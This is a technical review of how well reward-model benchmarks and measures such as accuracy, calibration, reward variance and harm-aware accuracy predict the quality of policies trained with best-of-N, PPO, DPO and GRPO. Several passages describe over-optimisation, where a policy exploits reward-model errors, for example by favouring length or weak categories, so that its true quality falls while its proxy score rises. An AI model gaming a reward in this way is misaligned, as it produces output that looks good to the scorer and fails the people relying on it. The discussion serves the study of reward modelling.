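| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the gain in score that is real | Improvement compared with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% almost doubles the improvement, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by only a sixth. So even where accuracy determines the result exactly, the same difference in accuracy matters less between good reward models than between poor ones.

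In the experiment, some combinations were far from the predicted curve. When the gold reward was the model with no flipped labels, optimising harder hardly ever lowered the gold score. When it was the model with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise can't lower quality, so the errors must have been concentrated among high-scoring responses.

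### Choosing better test pairs

The choice of prompts and responses affects how well a test predicts the policy's performance. Under best-of-N sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with improvement in mathematics, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Code showed a similar pattern. These results support testing on mathematics when a developer plans to use best-of-N sampling to improve mathematics answers. Under PPO, however, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another in PPO because a single policy learns from all of them.

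They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts, so the test set no longer exactly matched the prompts they used to judge the policies. Rewording had little effect on the best-of-N correlation, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew.

Testing only on responses from the policy that the developer plans to optimise brought no consistent benefit. These responses gave a correlation of 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, while RewardBench's original mixture of responses gave 0.75 and 0.61. Responses from three other language models gave correlations between 0.53 and 0.70.

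The quality of the responses mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward, then built tests from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a top-ranked and a middle-ranked response best predicted PPO results. They attribute the difference to PPO moving the policy further, so that it more often has to choose among very good responses. Best-of-1,280 sampling can't move more than about 6.2 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, while PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit.

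Using five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation between accuracy and improvement, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed total number of responses, collecting more for each prompt was generally better than adding prompts. The advantage was less clear when the researchers instead fixed the number of noisy human-style comparisons. Extra responses per prompt then helped best-of-N with diminishing returns and made no significant difference to PPO.

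*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives further support for testing with several responses. The benchmark covers 49 kinds of request and has more than 18,000 preference pairs, plus a part in which the reward model must score one good response above several worse ones. Rankings on the benchmark correlated positively with best-of-N results on other tests, and more strongly than RewardBench rankings did. The part with several responses predicted those results better than the pairs did.

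Calibration was a poor predictor. Wen and colleagues measured how far each reward model's predicted probabilities of winning differed from the actual frequencies, and this difference had a correlation of only 0.17 with best-of-N improvement and 0.06 with PPO improvement. These results are weak evidence against perplexity, which also depends on calibration, because the scale of the scores matters mainly when there is a KL penalty and the researchers didn't use one. For the same reason, we can learn little from the experiment about the value of calibration in ordinary RLHF.

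### Policies judged by human votes

For developers who want people to like their models, the most relevant standard is which model people choose. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies with nine public reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare the policies' responses. They also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to find out which measurements predicted the visitors' votes.

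The benchmark has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 leading language models, with votes from 6,120 people. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, with 32 responses to each from a single language model. A program or an answer key determines which of these responses are correct.

To train the policies, the researchers sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model picked its favourite, which they paired with a lower-ranked response, and they trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies and a few unmodified models:

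| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama 3.1 8B)* | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
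| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 9 points. Four of the nine policies scored below the model they started from, though by less than this margin. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy. The differences between policies are fairly small, since on the usual scale for these scores the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

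Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measurement. Accuracy on checkable answers was also informative, especially in mathematics, but less so overall, because people don't always prefer the correct answer. The highest correlation Frick and colleagues report is 0.80, which they obtained by giving the most weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, even if the reward model does well on average.

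How well a reward model ranked whole language models predicted almost nothing about the policy trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, the highest of the nine reward models, but its accuracy on individual pairs was the lowest. As with the PRISM reward models, ranking language models well doesn't help when every response comes from the same policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was also near the top of the first RewardBench. Frick and colleagues report that the RewardBench scores of top reward models correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the policies trained with them.

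Accuracy on human votes partly rewards a preference for longer responses. A baseline that always prefers the longer response reached 59.8%, a higher score than three of the nine reward models, though it got only 6% of pairs right when people had preferred the shorter response. One of those three reward models, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, produced a policy that was 22 points better than the original. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, including length, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

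Nine reward models are too few to establish which measurement is best. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark, and with nine independent points the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measurement and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations is usually an overestimate. Plain accuracy on all the human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores in the table, but only 0.28 without the two Athene models, which share authors with the paper.

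DPO also makes the test less demanding than full RLHF, because each reward model only chose among responses from the original policy and never scored anything the policy wrote during training. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that methods like PPO, which carry a greater risk of over-optimisation, may require different qualities in a reward model.

### RewardBench 2 under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues found the highest correlation when they checked RewardBench 2, their benchmark of sets of four responses. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and graded the selected responses. A reward model's average grade had a Pearson correlation of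 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. If the 113 reward models were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91.

They deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. With stronger ones, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the different tests no longer agreed well with one another. The 0.87 therefore comes from a setting where many responses are wrong and a good reward model can avoid choosing them.

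Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. (The best-of-16 averages come from a different set, so they aren't directly comparable with those after PPO.)

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with the policy's lineage and matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
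| Poor, with the policy's lineage and matching prompts | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine good, matching models, the benchmark score had little relation to the PPO result. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to just under 69 all produced policies that averaged about 60, roughly what the Tulu developers had achieved with DPO. The highest average, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark was more useful for identifying bad reward models. The worst, which scored 6.1, reduced the policy's average by 16 points.

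The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Running PPO again with a weaker KL penalty didn't solve the problem. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but their further training differed. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same lineage.

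The experiment doesn't explain the lineage effect. These reward models were good at choosing among the original policy's responses, so the problem probably comes from the responses the policy began to write during PPO, or from the way PPO used the scores. The experiment also tested only three reward models, and other combinations of models might behave differently.

The drop was smaller when the reward model had the right lineage but was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, using their own starting model and prompts, rather than download the finished model.

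The levelling-off may partly result from the method. Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each reward model and report the best saved version of the policy. A reward model that improves the policy for a while and then ruins it can therefore look as good as one that never causes a decline. Most developers also save several versions and pick one, but they need a reliable test to know which is best.

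### How a wide range raises the correlation

These results are easier to reconcile considering how much the reward models in each experiment differed. Suppose a policy's final result equals half its reward model's benchmark score plus an unrelated amount with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The unrelated amount represents everything the benchmark misses, including luck in training.

If the reward models' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, they contribute a standard deviation of 8 to the results, and the correlation is

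8 / √(8² + 4.5²) = 0.87.

Now take only strong reward models, with a standard deviation of 4 points. They contribute only 2, and the correlation becomes

2 / √(2² + 4.5²) = 0.41.

In both groups, an extra point on the benchmark predicts the same average improvement in the trained model. But if benchmark scores and trained models' performance follow a bell curve, the benchmark identifies the better of two reward models 84% of the time in the wide group and only 63% in the narrow one. A developer choosing between the leading reward models is choosing from a narrow group.

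Malik and colleagues' PPO results show a more extreme version of this. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| Those scoring at least 49.8 | 14 | −0.72 |
| Matching lineage and prompts | 12 | 0.88 |
| Matching lineage and prompts, scoring at least 49.8 | 9 | −0.26 |

Removing the three worst reward models turns a strong positive correlation into an equally strong negative one, because the Llama-based models then have the most influence on it. Among matching models, the positive correlation also depends on the three worst. The correlation of −0.26 across nine results doesn't mean that a lower benchmark score is better, because those results differ by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

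The same effect appears in the other experiments. Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their RewardBench scores could not differ much. Wen and colleagues trained another set of reward models on different amounts of data instead of flipping labels. Accuracy correlated much less with best-of-N results in this set than among reward models of different sizes, and they suggest this was because the accuracies were so similar.

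### Different optimisers and different standards

How well benchmark scores predict results also depends on the optimiser, even for a fixed set of reward models, so range can't explain everything. Among Malik and colleagues' nine good, matching models, the benchmark score correlates at 0.72 with best-of-16 results but at −0.26 with PPO results. The 0.72 partly depends on range, and falls to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker relation for PPO. Best-of-N sampling is closer to the benchmark's task of picking from a fixed set of responses, while PPO results also depend on the training settings and on how the reward model scores the policy's new responses.

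The experiments also measure the quality of a policy differently. Wen and colleagues use scores from another reward model, Frick and colleagues use votes from visitors to a website, and Malik and colleagues use results on standard tests. A reward model that favours long, attractive answers could produce a policy that does well in the votes but poorly on the tests. RewardBench 2 and the tests in the best-of-16 experiment both mostly measure correctness and instruction following, which probably contributes to the correlation of 0.87. The correlation with human votes might be lower.

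| Experiment | Reward models | Optimiser | Standard | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | Reinforcement learning | Human preference | Reversed order |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61, or 0.48 when repeated |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 |
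| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Standard tests | 0.72, but −0.26 among the nine good, matching models |

The most consistent result is that developers can use test scores to rule out bad reward models. The scores are also a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling, if the test resembles the intended use. For PPO, a developer with several good candidates still has to train policies with them to choose among them. RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model, while each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs used 16 processors for two days.

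## Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A benchmark gives each reward model one score, but a reward model's quality may depend on the policy it trains. The lineage effect in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs is one reason to think so. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the responses it writes. If a reward model ranks those responses perfectly but gives them almost equal scores, the policy learns very slowly. Errors matter only if they change which responses the policy moves towards, so some do no harm and a few help.

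### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, whose true order is A, B, C, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | Policy's probability | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | −1 |
| C | 1% | −1 | 0 |

The first reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. The second wrongly puts C above B, so its accuracy is 67%.

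A policy's probabilities come from numbers called logits, and raising a response's logit makes that response more likely. In the simplest case, each complete response has its own logit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that training then changes each logit at the rate

probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

The average score is −0.005 with the first reward model, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.495 × 0.015, or 0.0075. With the second, the average is 0 and the rate is 0.495, about 66 times as fast. The second reward model also lowers B's logit, while the first raises it slightly because C's low score leaves B above the average. If training continues, A takes less than a hundredth as long to reach a probability of 90% with the second reward model. The second model's mistake about C does almost no harm, because the policy hardly ever writes C.

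### Reward variance and the flat objective

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing property reward variance. For responses sampled from the policy on a given prompt, it is the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. In the example, the reward variance is 0.01 for the first reward model and 0.99 for the second. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it places almost no limit on the variance.

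Training follows the slope of the objective, which is how much the average score changes when the policy's parameters change slightly. A small change in the parameters moves probability from some responses to others. If all the likely responses score about the same, moving probability among them barely changes the average, and the slope is close to zero. A rare response with a very different score doesn't help much, because its effect on the slope is proportional to its probability.

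A slope that is nearly flat at the start could still become steep soon afterwards. Razin and colleagues rule this out by proving that low variance also limits how quickly the slope can change. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is therefore at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Making the variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores, and with or without a KL penalty.

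The bound is much too loose to predict real training times, since its constant shrinks with the square of the maximum response length. The bound also depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its logits. If that sensitivity grew a lot during training, it could offset low variance. And because the bound only gives a minimum training time, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

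### Perfect accuracy against almost none

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost always wrong. Their accurate model ranks the responses correctly but squeezes all the scores into a range of width 1/*T*, where *T* can be as large as one likes. The time needed to reach a given improvement is then at least proportional to *T*.

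The inaccurate reward model gives a score of 1 to a single response that is good enough to provide the desired improvement. It gives all other responses scores near zero, in the reverse of their true order. It can rank a pair correctly only if the pair includes the chosen response, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training still moves the policy quickly to the chosen response, regardless of how the others are ordered. The time this takes is at most proportional to 1 divided by the response's initial probability, so the policy must already produce it occasionally.

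The full version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so it doesn't imply that accuracy is bad for training. A reward model can use the whole range of scores, as the first one does by giving C a score of −1, and still train the policy slowly because it separates the policy's usual responses poorly.

These proofs assume exact slopes and infinitely small training steps, while real training estimates the slope from a few sampled responses. The comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes that each complete response has its own logit, so learning about one response does not directly affect similar ones.

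### Tests on language models

To see whether the theory applies to real training, Razin and colleagues started with Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and trained five other reward models on preferences labelled by it. These five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was a copy of the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which keeps the ranking perfect but lowers the variance. The researchers put all the reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them:

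| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with reduced variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with each one, using RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute. The reduced-variance copy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

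The copy's failure confirms the mechanism, but the researchers built the copy to give the policy almost nothing to learn from on half the prompts. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this fault.

The correlations are more informative about ordinary reward models, although each comes from only about six of them. This table shows how well three measures predicted the rise in gold reward after the first epoch, in the main experiment and three variations:

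| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B with a different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |

Variance alone was a good predictor only in the first experiment. It better predicted the rise in the reward model's own score, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98. This is expected, because variance affects how fast the policy moves, while accuracy affects whether it moves in the right direction. In the last experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance did little to distinguish them. The negative correlations for accuracy are partly due to the artificial copy, which is perfectly accurate but leads to slow learning.

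### One reward model, several policies

The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove that, as a result, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose two responses are both very good. One reward model gives the first a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for the second. A policy that often writes the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model. The second reward model gives nearly everything that policy writes the same score, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. For a policy with the opposite tendencies, the second reward model is the better teacher. The better reward model can differ between the two policies even if they start with the same average true reward.

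To test this with real models, the researchers used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train six policies with up to about 3 billion. Each of the three smaller policies gained the most gold reward from a different reward model, although one of these leads was too small to be meaningful. The three larger policies all gained the most from the same reward model, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker there.

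High reward variance alone did not make a reward model a good teacher. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and its own scores rose the most in training, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses. When Pythia-2.8B was the policy, RM-Gemma-2B's score rose by 0.583 but the gold reward rose by only 0.094, the smallest gold-reward gain of the four reward models.

### Why rescaling is not enough

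Multiplying every score by ten makes the variance 100 times larger, but it enlarges the sampling noise as much as the useful signal, since the policy estimates the slope from a small sample of responses. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling did not change the pattern in their preliminary experiments. Rescaling also doesn't fully solve the problem in the example with A, B and C. Scaling up the first reward model's scores until their variance is also 0.99 still leaves A's logit rising 6.7 times more slowly than with the second model, because nearly all of the first model's variance comes from C.

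For each prompt, a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses, subtracts the average score from each response's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that this division can speed up learning if training on one prompt doesn't interfere with another. In their tests on mathematics problems, where rewards came from checking whether answers were correct, dividing by the standard deviation helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference to one with 7 billion.

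Dividing a reward model's scores by their standard deviation on each prompt can magnify the errors in them. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. Errors then make up 90% of the variance in the scores. Because the scores are close together, this prompt would have little influence on training without the division, but the division makes it count as much as a prompt whose scores reflect large, real differences in quality.

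*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for sampling noise. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error in its estimate of the slope is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, not dividing by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of a policy's responses.

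Another approach changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores for each prompt to make their variance as large as possible without changing their average, exceeding the original range or reversing the order of any two responses. The solution gives the top responses the maximum score and the bottom ones the minimum, with at most one other value in between. The paper reports much faster training than with ordinary GRPO, so two sets of scores that never rank a pair of responses in opposite orders can still train a policy at different speeds. But the method creates many ties, so the policy can no longer learn which of two good responses is better.

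### Errors that help and errors that harm

Reward variance measures how much the scores differ, but not which responses score higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the same logit formula to work out which reward model errors affect the policy.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. If a response scores below the policy's average, training pushes it down, so it rarely matters how wrong the score is, unless the response is actually the best one. Errors on responses that the policy rarely generates also have little effect at first, because the formula multiplies by the probability of each response.

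The guarantee for rare responses weakens quickly as training continues. A simple version of the theorem guarantees final probabilities within 1 percentage point of those from training on the true reward only if the misjudged responses start with a probability below about one in a million. Doubling the amount of training lowers this limit to about one in 24 billion. This is a worst-case result, but it explains how an error can be harmless early in training and still cause over-optimisation later.

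A reward error can even help if the policy would otherwise settle for a mediocre response. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 90% of the time and bad ones the remaining 9%, which for simplicity we treat as one response. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the values the researchers used in their simulations. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a faulty reward that gives the mediocre response −1:

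| Response | Initial probability | Change in logit with true rewards | Change in logit with the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 90% | +0.144 | −0.018 |
| Bad | 9% | −0.148 | −0.002 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises 40 times as fast as the best one's because the policy produces the mediocre response so often. The probability of the best response therefore falls at first. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, nearly every reward is 0.8, so the rewards barely vary and learning stalls. With the faulty reward, the policy moves directly towards the best response.

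The faulty reward starts with the lower variance, 0.04 compared with 0.27. High initial variance is therefore not always better, because it may reflect a strong pull towards the wrong response.

The researchers prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. The proof assumes that learning about one response has no direct effect on the others. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and a low score for the mediocre response may then be harmful.

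By the same reasoning, giving a bad response the highest score is harmful because it leads the policy towards that response. Giving a common bad response a middling score can also do harm, because it can keep the policy producing that response even though the best response still scores higher.

They found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When the model earned half a point for each instruction it followed, it could learn only the easier one. When it earned a reward only for following both, it learned both in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest.

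### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns these ideas into a test. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of (preferred score, policy's average score for the prompt).

Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response −0.5 and the rejected one −0.2, and the policy's average reward is 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both responses less likely. Harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ordinary accuracy, and in some cases it is too forgiving, since a reward model that scored every test response below the policy's average would get 100%.

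The researchers used 13 reward models to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, running each combination three times. ArmoRM was again the gold reward. They measured accuracy on UltraFeedback prompts also used to train the policies. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

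Their published results also show what would happen if a developer simply chose the reward model with the highest score on each test. The table gives the share of the largest possible gain that the developer would lose:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 18% | 0% | 24% |
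| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The same reward model was the most accurate on the training prompts for all four policies, but its gains ranked only sixth, tenth, seventh and ninth among the 13 reward models. For both Llama policies, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain, but it was the same one both times, so the result may not generalise. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, harm-aware accuracy was almost identical to ordinary accuracy, probably because that policy's average scores were too low for many errors to count as harmless.

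Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts, and its correlations with the gains were negative. Accuracy on the training prompts ranged only from 78% to 86%, which may partly explain the weak correlations there. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 ranged from 39% to 74%, so a narrow range can't explain those results.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, shows how much can depend on the policy. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8% in every case:

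| Policy | Change in gold reward | How often a GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the original |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.281 | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.220 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.969 | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.9% |

InternLM2-1.8B-Reward gave OLMo the largest gain of any reward model but ruined a Llama policy. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict this failure either. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward scored 85.0% on that measure for the Llama policy, higher than four reward models that improved the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models but gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct its second-largest gain and its highest win rate, 76.9%.

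### Speed and the final result

One objection to the work on reward variance is that developers care about the finished policy, not how quickly it improves. Razin and colleagues' experiments partly support this. With longer training, policies trained on learned reward models stopped gaining gold reward sooner than policies trained on the gold reward itself, and their gold reward sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the original policy. The researchers also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, which involves no training.

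Speed still matters in RLHF, because developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, partly to avoid over-optimisation. With a KL penalty, the gaps between scores also affect the final result, however long training lasts. In the example with A, B and C, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the best possible policy gives A only 52.5% of the time under the first reward model, but more than 99.9% under the second. A weaker penalty would raise the first figure.

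### When the gold reward is a model

Another objection is that the gold reward in these experiments is itself a reward model. This doesn't affect the theorems, which apply to any true reward, but it does affect the evidence about which tests work. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also reports results with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B instead of ArmoRM as the gold reward, and harm-aware accuracy still did better than ordinary accuracy. But in the published figures for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, ordinary accuracy also became a much better predictor. Its rank correlation with the gain was about −0.11 under ArmoRM and 0.76 under the Skywork model.

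Similarity between reward models probably explains much of this change. Five of the 13 reward models used for training belonged to the same Skywork family as the new gold reward, and they produced the five largest gains. Under ArmoRM, the same five had ranked between fifth and ninth. The weak correlations in the main experiment therefore depend partly on the choice of gold reward. The GPT judge's verdicts confirm the most extreme failures, but humans did not judge the trained policies in either set of experiments.

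### Tests that require a policy

Calculating perplexity requires only a language model and a text. A reward model's ordinary accuracy and perplexity don't require a second model either, so they can't reflect differences between the policies it might be used to train.

Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy are defined only for a particular policy, and their values change as that policy learns. Measuring them at the start of training takes fairly little compute. Razin and colleagues used ten responses to each of 500 prompts, and a developer can reuse the same responses to compare any number of reward models. But detecting a later collapse in variance requires new responses from the partly trained policy.
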